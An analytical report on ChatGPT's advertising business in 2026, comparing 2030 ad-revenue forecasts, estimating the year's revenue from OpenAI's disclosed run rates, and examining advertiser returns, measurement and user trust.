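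So the $102 billion figures attributed to OpenAI, Barclays and Enders are probably all the same forecast. On LinkedIn, Elliott blamed the high forecasts for chatbots on "lazy forecasting, and obvious ulterior motives". The charge of lazy forecasting seems fair here.

### Independent estimates for ChatGPT

After OpenAI announced that it would show ads, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, thought it reasonable to expect several billion dollars in ad revenue in 2026 and "$25B+ by 2030". Windows Central's *OpenAI could generate $25 billion in annual ad revenue by 2030* gives the 2030 figure as "up to $25 billion", although Mahaney's figure was a minimum.

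Guideline, a company that tracks ad spending, was more cautious about 2030. MediaPost's *Benchmarking The Chatbot Ad Market* reports that Guideline's chief insights officer, Sean Wright, expected ChatGPT to sell $3.4 billion of ads in 2026 and between $10 billion and nearly $20 billion in 2030. Wright looked at the growth of Hulu, Meta and TikTok, the size of the search market and the share of revenue OpenAI hoped to get from ads. He first calculated $4.9 billion for 2026, then lowered it because OpenAI would need time to build a sales operation. He admitted that the 2030 range was closer to futurism than to economics.

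The main independent support for OpenAI's forecast comes from New Street Research, a firm that advises investors. In July, it described how ChatGPT could pass $100 billion in ad revenue in less than four years, according to MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026). This was the last in a series of scenarios. A scenario is a weaker claim than a forecast because it describes only what could happen if its assumptions hold.

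WPP Media's prediction of more than $100 billion covers all generative search, including Google's AI answers. The company expects the category to grow from $5.1 billion in 2026 to $32 billion in 2028, according to Marketing-Interactive. OpenAI's own forecast of $25 billion for 2028 would be 78% of that year's total.

WPP Media evidently counts far fewer ordinary search listings than EMARKETER, since its world figure for 2026 is less than a sixth of EMARKETER's US figure. Excluding those listings, EMARKETER expects about $29 billion of US spending in 2030. WPP Media's forecast implies $40 billion if the US share falls to the country's share of all advertising, or $60 billion if it stays at 60%. WPP Media is therefore more optimistic about AI search, but not necessarily about ChatGPT.

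Both firms have to estimate how much search advertising to attribute to AI, because advertisers can't buy space next to Google's AI Overviews separately. In Digiday's *WPP forecasts AI search ads to become fastest growing channel in advertising*, WPP Media's Kate Scott-Dawkins calls the forecast "an exercise in modelling an abstraction of reality". She expects the money to come partly from traditional search and shopping sites. That helps explain why WPP Media's June forecast showed total advertising growth slowing to 6.5% in 2030 despite the boom in AI search, according to MediaPost's *Thar's Gold In Them Thar LLMs, Just Not For Advertising*.

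The table sets each 2030 figure against a world digital advertising market of $1,070 billion to $1,435 billion, the range used earlier.

| Forecaster | Date | Region | What it covers | 2030 figure | Share of world market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMARKETER | May 2026 | United States | All standalone chatbots | $5.41 billion | 0.4% to 0.5% |
| EMARKETER | May 2026 | United States | All ads in or next to AI answers | $68.25 billion | 4.8% to 6.4% |
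| Guideline | Early 2026 | Not stated | ChatGPT | $10 billion to $20 billion | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Evercore ISI | Early 2026 | Not stated | OpenAI | $25 billion or more | at least 1.7% to 2.3% |
| WPP Media | June 2026 | World | Chatbots and AI search answers | over $100 billion | at least 7.0% to 9.3% |
| New Street Research | July 2026 | Not stated | ChatGPT, in one scenario | over $100 billion | at least 7.0% to 9.3% |
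| Barclays | April 2026 | World | ChatGPT, apparently from OpenAI | $102 billion | 7.1% to 9.5% |
| Enders Analysis | By May 2026 | Not stated | ChatGPT, apparently from OpenAI | $102 billion | 7.1% to 9.5% |

### How the forecasts look in December 2026

ChatGPT's run rates suggest a little over $700 million of ad revenue worldwide in 2026. Guideline's forecast of $3.4 billion was nearly five times that, and Evercore's forecast of "several billion" also looks far too high. EMARKETER's forecast of $0.96 billion for all US chatbots is the closest, but it may still be too high, because some of ChatGPT's revenue comes from other countries and rival chatbots sell few ads.

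EMARKETER had more information than Guideline because it made its forecast in May, after three months of ads, while Guideline had only OpenAI's announcement. WPP Media's figure is harder to check because Google doesn't report its revenue from AI answers separately.

An accurate estimate for 2026 doesn't guarantee an accurate one for 2030. ChatGPT's ads reached a run rate of $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes. EMARKETER's 2030 figure, doubled to cover the world, is 5.4 times that run rate, Guideline's range is five to ten times, Evercore's $25 billion is 12.5 times, and OpenAI's $100 billion is 50 times. Meta's ad revenue grew 5.4-fold, and Google's 6.7-fold, in the four years after each company first sold more than $2.5 billion of ads in a year. EMARKETER therefore expects chatbots as a group to grow about as fast as Meta did, which is modest given that ChatGPT's run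 rate rose twentyfold between March and November. Evercore's forecast would require OpenAI's ad revenue to grow about twice as much as Google's did.

None of these forecasters appears to have published a new 2030 figure for ChatGPT since the summer. EMARKETER repeated its $5.41 billion figure in August, shortly before OpenAI announced that its ads had reached a run rate of $1 billion.

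## What ChatGPT's advertising has earned and how it has performed

OpenAI will probably earn between $700 million and $800 million from ChatGPT's ads in 2026, about 30% of the $2.5 billion it projected in April. The company has disclosed run rates for its ads rather than revenue, so this estimate depends on four run rates and how long each one applied.

### The four run rates

OpenAI showed its first ads on February 9. About six weeks later, it claimed that the US pilot had passed a run rate of $100 million, according to EMARKETER. On August 31, OpenAI announced that it had reached $1 billion in less than 200 days. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the run rate at $2 billion before the holiday period and $3 billion after Cyber Monday.

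Friar said at an Axios summit that the $3 billion figure scales up a single day's sales, and cautioned that it was too early to know whether sales would stay at that level. iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026), an Argentine news report on her remarks, includes the single-day basis, which EconoTimes left out.

An annual run rate of $3 billion equals $8.2 million of ads a day, and a run rate of $2 billion equals $5.5 million. The jump from $2 billion to $3 billion therefore reflects about $2.7 million of additional ads sold on one of the busiest online shopping days of the year, so the $2 billion figure is a much better guide to the size of the business.

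It isn't clear what period OpenAI used for the other three figures. OpenAI declined to comment when Forlini asked how it calculates the run rate for its total revenue. If the $1 billion run rate in August was based on an unusually good day or week, OpenAI sold less than $83 million of ads that month.

### What the run rates add up to

To turn run rates into revenue, one has to assume how sales moved between them. The simplest reasonable assumption is steady percentage growth. The average run rate over a period is then the difference between the two run rates divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. Between late March and the end of August, that gives:

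($1,000 million − $100 million) ÷ ln(10) = $900 million ÷ 2.303 = $391 million a year.

Those 161 days are 44% of a year, so OpenAI would have sold about $172 million of ads during that period. The table uses the same method for the rest of the year, except the first six weeks. For those weeks it uses a simple average, because steady percentage growth can't start from zero.

| Period in 2026 | Run rate | Average run rate | Days | Revenue |
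|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 23 | $0 to $100 million | $50 million | 42 | $6 million |
| March 23 to August 31 | $100 million to $1 billion | $391 million | 161 | $172 million |
| August 31 to November 15 | $1 billion to $2 billion | $1,443 million | 76 | $300 million |
| November 15 to December 31 | $2 billion | $2,000 million | 46 | $252 million |
| Total | | | 325 | $730 million |

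The November 15 date is a guess. According to iProUP, Friar said the rise from $2 billion to $3 billion took less than a month, so the $2 billion figure dates from sometime in November. If sales stayed at the Cyber Monday level for all of December, the total would be about $815 million.

Whether or not growth is steady, OpenAI will sell at most half of what it projected, provided that the disclosed run rates are sound and sales didn't rise above them between disclosures. If the run rate stayed at each level until the day OpenAI reached the next one, revenue for the year would be about $500 million. If it instead jumped to each new level as soon as OpenAI had passed the previous one, and reached $3 billion in mid-November, revenue would be $1.25 billion.

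The one outside estimate available for comparison comes from AdClarity, a service that estimates advertisers' spending. It put spending on ChatGPT ads at $70.7 million in October, while the steady-growth calculation gives about $130 million. AdClarity's figure implies an annual run rate of about $850 million, less than OpenAI had announced two months earlier. AdClarity probably covers only part of the market, since iProUP warns that the estimate doesn't represent OpenAI's worldwide revenue. Using AdClarity's figure for October would lower the year's total to about $670 million.

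Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. The company projected about $35 billion of total revenue for 2026, according to EconoTimes, so ads would supply about 2% of it, compared with 7% if they had brought in $2.5 billion. Ads rose from about 2.5% of OpenAI's total run rate in August to 4% by late November, because the ad business doubled while total revenue stalled. Advertisers evidently kept spending despite GPT-6.2's poor reception.

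### The growth OpenAI still needs

Ad revenue would have to grow from $730 million by a factor of about 3.4 every year to reach $100 billion in 2030, compared with 2.5 in the forecast. The 3.4 figure slightly overstates the growth needed, because 2026 includes months when OpenAI had barely begun to sell ads. If OpenAI enters 2027 at a run rate of $2 billion, tripling its ad sales every year would be enough. The table shows its ad revenue for each year at that pace.

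| Year | OpenAI's forecast | Steady growth from a $2 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | $0.7 billion (estimate) |
| 2027 | $11 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2028 | $25 billion | $11 billion |
| 2029 | $53 billion | $33 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion | $100 billion |

On this path, OpenAI would fall two-thirds short of its 2027 projection. To still reach $100 billion, it would have to add $67 billion in the final year, more than Google has ever added in one year.

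Catching up in 2027 would be even harder. To book $11 billion that year from a starting run rate of $2 billion, OpenAI would need sales to grow by 26% every month. It would finish the year at a run rate of $33 billion, well above the $25 billion it projected for all of 2028. Sales grew faster than that in 2026, by about 54% a month between March and August and 32% a month between August and mid-November, but growth is slowing and the ad business is no longer tiny.

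### From one country to 89

By late June OpenAI was testing ads in seven markets, including the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan. investingLive (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reported that Brazil and Mexico would follow within weeks and India after that.

The expansion then sped up. At the end of August, OpenAI was running ads in more than 40 countries. On the day it announced the $1 billion run rate, it opened its self-service ad system to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa.

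| Date | Run rate | Countries or markets | Advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million | 1 | more than 600 |
| Late June | not disclosed | 7 | thousands |
| August 31 | $1 billion | more than 40 | tens of thousands |
| Early December | $2 billion before the holidays | 89 | more than 100,000 |

EconoTimes dates the 89-country figure to August, which conflicts with OpenAI's own count and with the 63 countries Rijo reported for late September. The early December date in the table comes from iProUP.

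The number of advertisers grew much faster than revenue. In March, revenue of $100 million a year averaged about $167,000 for each of the 600 advertisers reported in Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. By late November, revenue of $2 billion a year averaged $20,000 for each of 100,000 advertisers. The true average is higher, because the 100,000 includes every business that has ever used the service, and some have surely stopped. Even so, OpenAI has clearly moved from a few large accounts to many small ones.

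The self-service Ads Manager, which OpenAI began opening to US businesses in May, made this possible. Axios noted that it would matter most to smaller businesses that can't afford to hand all their ad buying to large agencies. By the end of August, small and medium-sized businesses supplied a "material share" of the ad business, according to OpenAI, which did not give a percentage.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad and records a sale

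ChatGPT's ad system starts with the current conversation. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that their kitchen has underfloor heating and that they have $2,000 for a new floor. The system can look for an advertiser that sells suitable flooring at that price. Depending on the country and the person's settings, it can also use information from elsewhere in ChatGPT. If the same person had asked about training a large dog a month earlier, an ad for scratch-resistant flooring might be a better choice.

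According to OpenAI, ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and advertisers can't see users' private conversations. Advertisers therefore have to trust the system to match their ads to suitable conversations. OpenAI's August announcement gives no formula for weighing an advertiser's bid against the relevance of its ad, so it's hard to compare the system with Google's auction, where a relevant ad can beat a higher bid.

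OpenAI also spent the summer building tools to connect ads with sales. Its Pixel is code that shops put on their websites to report purchases, much like Meta's software. With the Conversions API, the shop's server sends the report instead, so reporting still works if the visitor's browser blocks the code. More than 50 technology and measurement companies now work with the platform.

The reports also help the ad system learn which conversations lead to sales. An advertiser can then ask for purchases rather than clicks, and the system bids more for an ad space when it estimates that a purchase is likely. This bidding needs a lot of data to work well. A shop with five sales a month from ChatGPT provides very little, so much of the benefit comes only after many shops have sent in reports.

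Shops can also upload a list of their products, limit ads to certain places and choose custom audiences, such as their existing customers. Google and Meta have offered most of this for years. OpenAI is catching up quickly, but apart from the conversations themselves, it doesn't yet give advertisers much that they can't get elsewhere.

### New countries or more revenue per user

A rough calculation suggests that new countries do not account for most of the growth in ad revenue, even though OpenAI went from one country to 89.

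Mobile Dev Memo estimated that 15% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States. That was about 135 million people in March, so the pilot's $100 million run rate came to 74 cents per U.S. user. At 1.2 billion weekly users, the same 15% is 180 million people. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its ad revenue comes from ads shown to Americans, so the table shows three possible shares.

| US share of the $2 billion run rate | Revenue per US weekly user | Increase since March |
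|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8.89 | 12-fold |
| 60% | $6.67 | 9-fold |
| 40% | $4.44 | 6-fold |

Higher revenue per user contributed more to the growth in the run rate than new countries did. Even if 60% of the revenue now came from other countries, revenue per American user would have risen sixfold. The twentyfold rise in the run rate would then be the product of 1.33 times as many American users, six times the revenue from each of them, and a factor of 2.5 from other countries (1.33 × 6 × 2.5 = 20).

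This is good news for OpenAI, because the forecast depends mainly on revenue per user and ads can expand to only a limited number of countries. But the increase came from a very low base. At the launch price of $60 per thousand ads, $100 million a year pays for 1.7 billion ads, or 32 million a week, so the average American user would have seen about one ad every four weeks. A service that shows so few ads can raise its revenue per user severalfold just by showing more.

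The price had also fallen to $25 per thousand ads by mid-April. If it is still about $25, a run rate of $2 billion requires 80 billion ads a year, 48 times as many as in March. OpenAI's growth so far has come from selling far more ads at a lower price, the reverse of what Meta did in 2014 and 2015.

How many more ads ChatGPT can show depends on how many conversations are suitable for them. If people send as many messages as they did in the summer of 2025, 80 billion ads would be about one for every 20 messages. If 20% of messages have commercial intent, as OpenAI's head of ad sales, Dave Dugan, claims, there is room for about four times as many ads. If only the 2.1% of messages about products to buy are suitable, OpenAI is already putting ads next to many conversations that aren't about shopping, and any additional ads would be less relevant.

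The main weakness of this calculation is the $25 price, because advertisers now pay for clicks or results in most campaigns. If OpenAI earns less than $25 per thousand impressions from those campaigns, it must be showing more ads than estimated here and has less room to add more.

### What advertisers got for their money

Advertisers reported in the spring that people clicked on fewer than one in a hundred ads. At that rate, each click cost more than $6 when a thousand ads cost $60, and would cost more than $2.50 at $25 per thousand. A shop that earns an average of $4 per click before ad costs would lose money at the first price but could make a profit at the second, so the lower price probably attracted advertisers who would otherwise have stayed away. The price drop also suggests that advertisers at launch were paying partly for novelty.

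OpenAI shared two results in August. Over 28 days, one online shop's sales were three times its ad spending. A technology partner reported that more than 80% of the visitors its clients got from ChatGPT ads were new customers.

A shop whose sales are three times its ad spending profits only if it keeps more than a third of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods. If it keeps 40 cents, it earns 20 cents on each dollar of advertising. If it keeps 30 cents, it loses 10. The second result measures who visited, and a new visitor who buys nothing is worth little. OpenAI also chose these two examples from tens of thousands of advertisers, so they don't show how the average advertiser did.

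A few days before OpenAI's announcement, advertising agencies wrote on LinkedIn that ChatGPT ads weren't performing well for them, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). These posts are also weak evidence, because agencies with bad results have more reason to post than those making money, and some may have been judging campaigns from before the newer tools were ready.

Poor measurement could explain some of the complaints, because a profitable campaign can appear to lose money if the tracking tool misses half the sales it brings in. Two weeks earlier, MediaPost's *OpenAI's New Revenue Officer Comes From Alphabet's Wiz* (2026) argued that OpenAI had to improve its tracking tools before more advertisers would raise their budgets.

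Revenue then doubled between the end of August and November. That would be surprising if the ads didn't work at all, but it doesn't prove that they do, because companies often set aside money to test a new kind of advertising. More than 100,000 businesses have tried the service. If 40,000 of them each spent $4,000 on a trial in the same month, OpenAI would sell $160 million of ads, which is nearly a month's revenue at a $2 billion run rate. If none of them came back, it would need another 40,000 the next month to match that. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the share of advertisers who keep buying after their first few months, which would be much better evidence of whether the ads work than the total number of advertisers.

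### Why tracked sales can overstate the effect of ads

Some people who buy a product after clicking an ad would have bought it without the ad. This is a particular problem for ads aimed at people who have already explained what they want. Somebody who asks ChatGPT to compare two brands of running shoes may well be about to buy one of them anyway.

A controlled experiment can measure how many of the sales credited to ads were caused by them. Suppose a shoe company has two million potential customers on ChatGPT, and OpenAI randomly chooses half of them to see the company's ads. The ads cost $30,000, and the tracking tools credit them with 1,500 sales at $60 each, or $90,000, three times the spending. But if 3,000 people in the first group bought shoes during the campaign, and 2,400 in the group without ads also did, the ads caused only about 600 sales. Those sales brought in $36,000, or 1.2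 times the spending, so the company probably lost money after covering the cost of the shoes.

OpenAI mentioned no comparison group for either of the results it gave in August. The online shop's threefold return could be almost entirely due to the ads, or it could be more like the shoe company's. Large advertisers that already run such experiments on Google and Meta will want to run them on ChatGPT before they move large sums there. OpenAI has promised that its next steps will include expanded measurement, new ad formats and more countries.

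### What people think of the ads and what they do

Friar also spoke in December about investors' concern that ads will make users trust ChatGPT less, iProUP reported. Surveys partly support this concern. In the Ipsos survey, 63% of consumers agreed that ads make them trust AI answers less, but in a Forrester survey, 83% said they would keep using the services.

Both can be true, but respondents could say they would leave ChatGPT without having to find a replacement or give up their old conversations, or say they would stay without having sat through a year of ads. People are also bad at predicting their own habits, and respondents to a survey about ads in general don't know how many they will see or how annoying those ads will be. The 83% could also include many people who would stay but ask ChatGPT fewer questions, or go elsewhere when they want to buy something, in which case OpenAI would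 keep those users but lose much of the revenue.

Users' behavior so far looks more encouraging. ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users to 1.2 billion while OpenAI was adding ads in one country after another, even though people who disliked the ads could switch to another chatbot, such as Google's Gemini. Two days before OpenAI announced its plans in January, Google had said it had no current plans to put ads in the Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). Still, ChatGPT's audience might have grown faster without ads, and most of those users had seen very few ads.

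OpenAI has data that could answer the question. It said in August that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong during the expansion, but gave no numbers. In June, Dugan said people were clicking away after seeing an ad far less often than when testing began, investingLive reported. That could mean the ads had become more relevant, or that people had got used to ignoring them, which would be bad for advertisers.

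The most worrying sign is Apptopia's estimate that time spent per daily user fell 18% from early March to mid-May. Ads had barely spread beyond the United States by then, so if time spent fell just as much in countries without ads, ads were probably not the reason.
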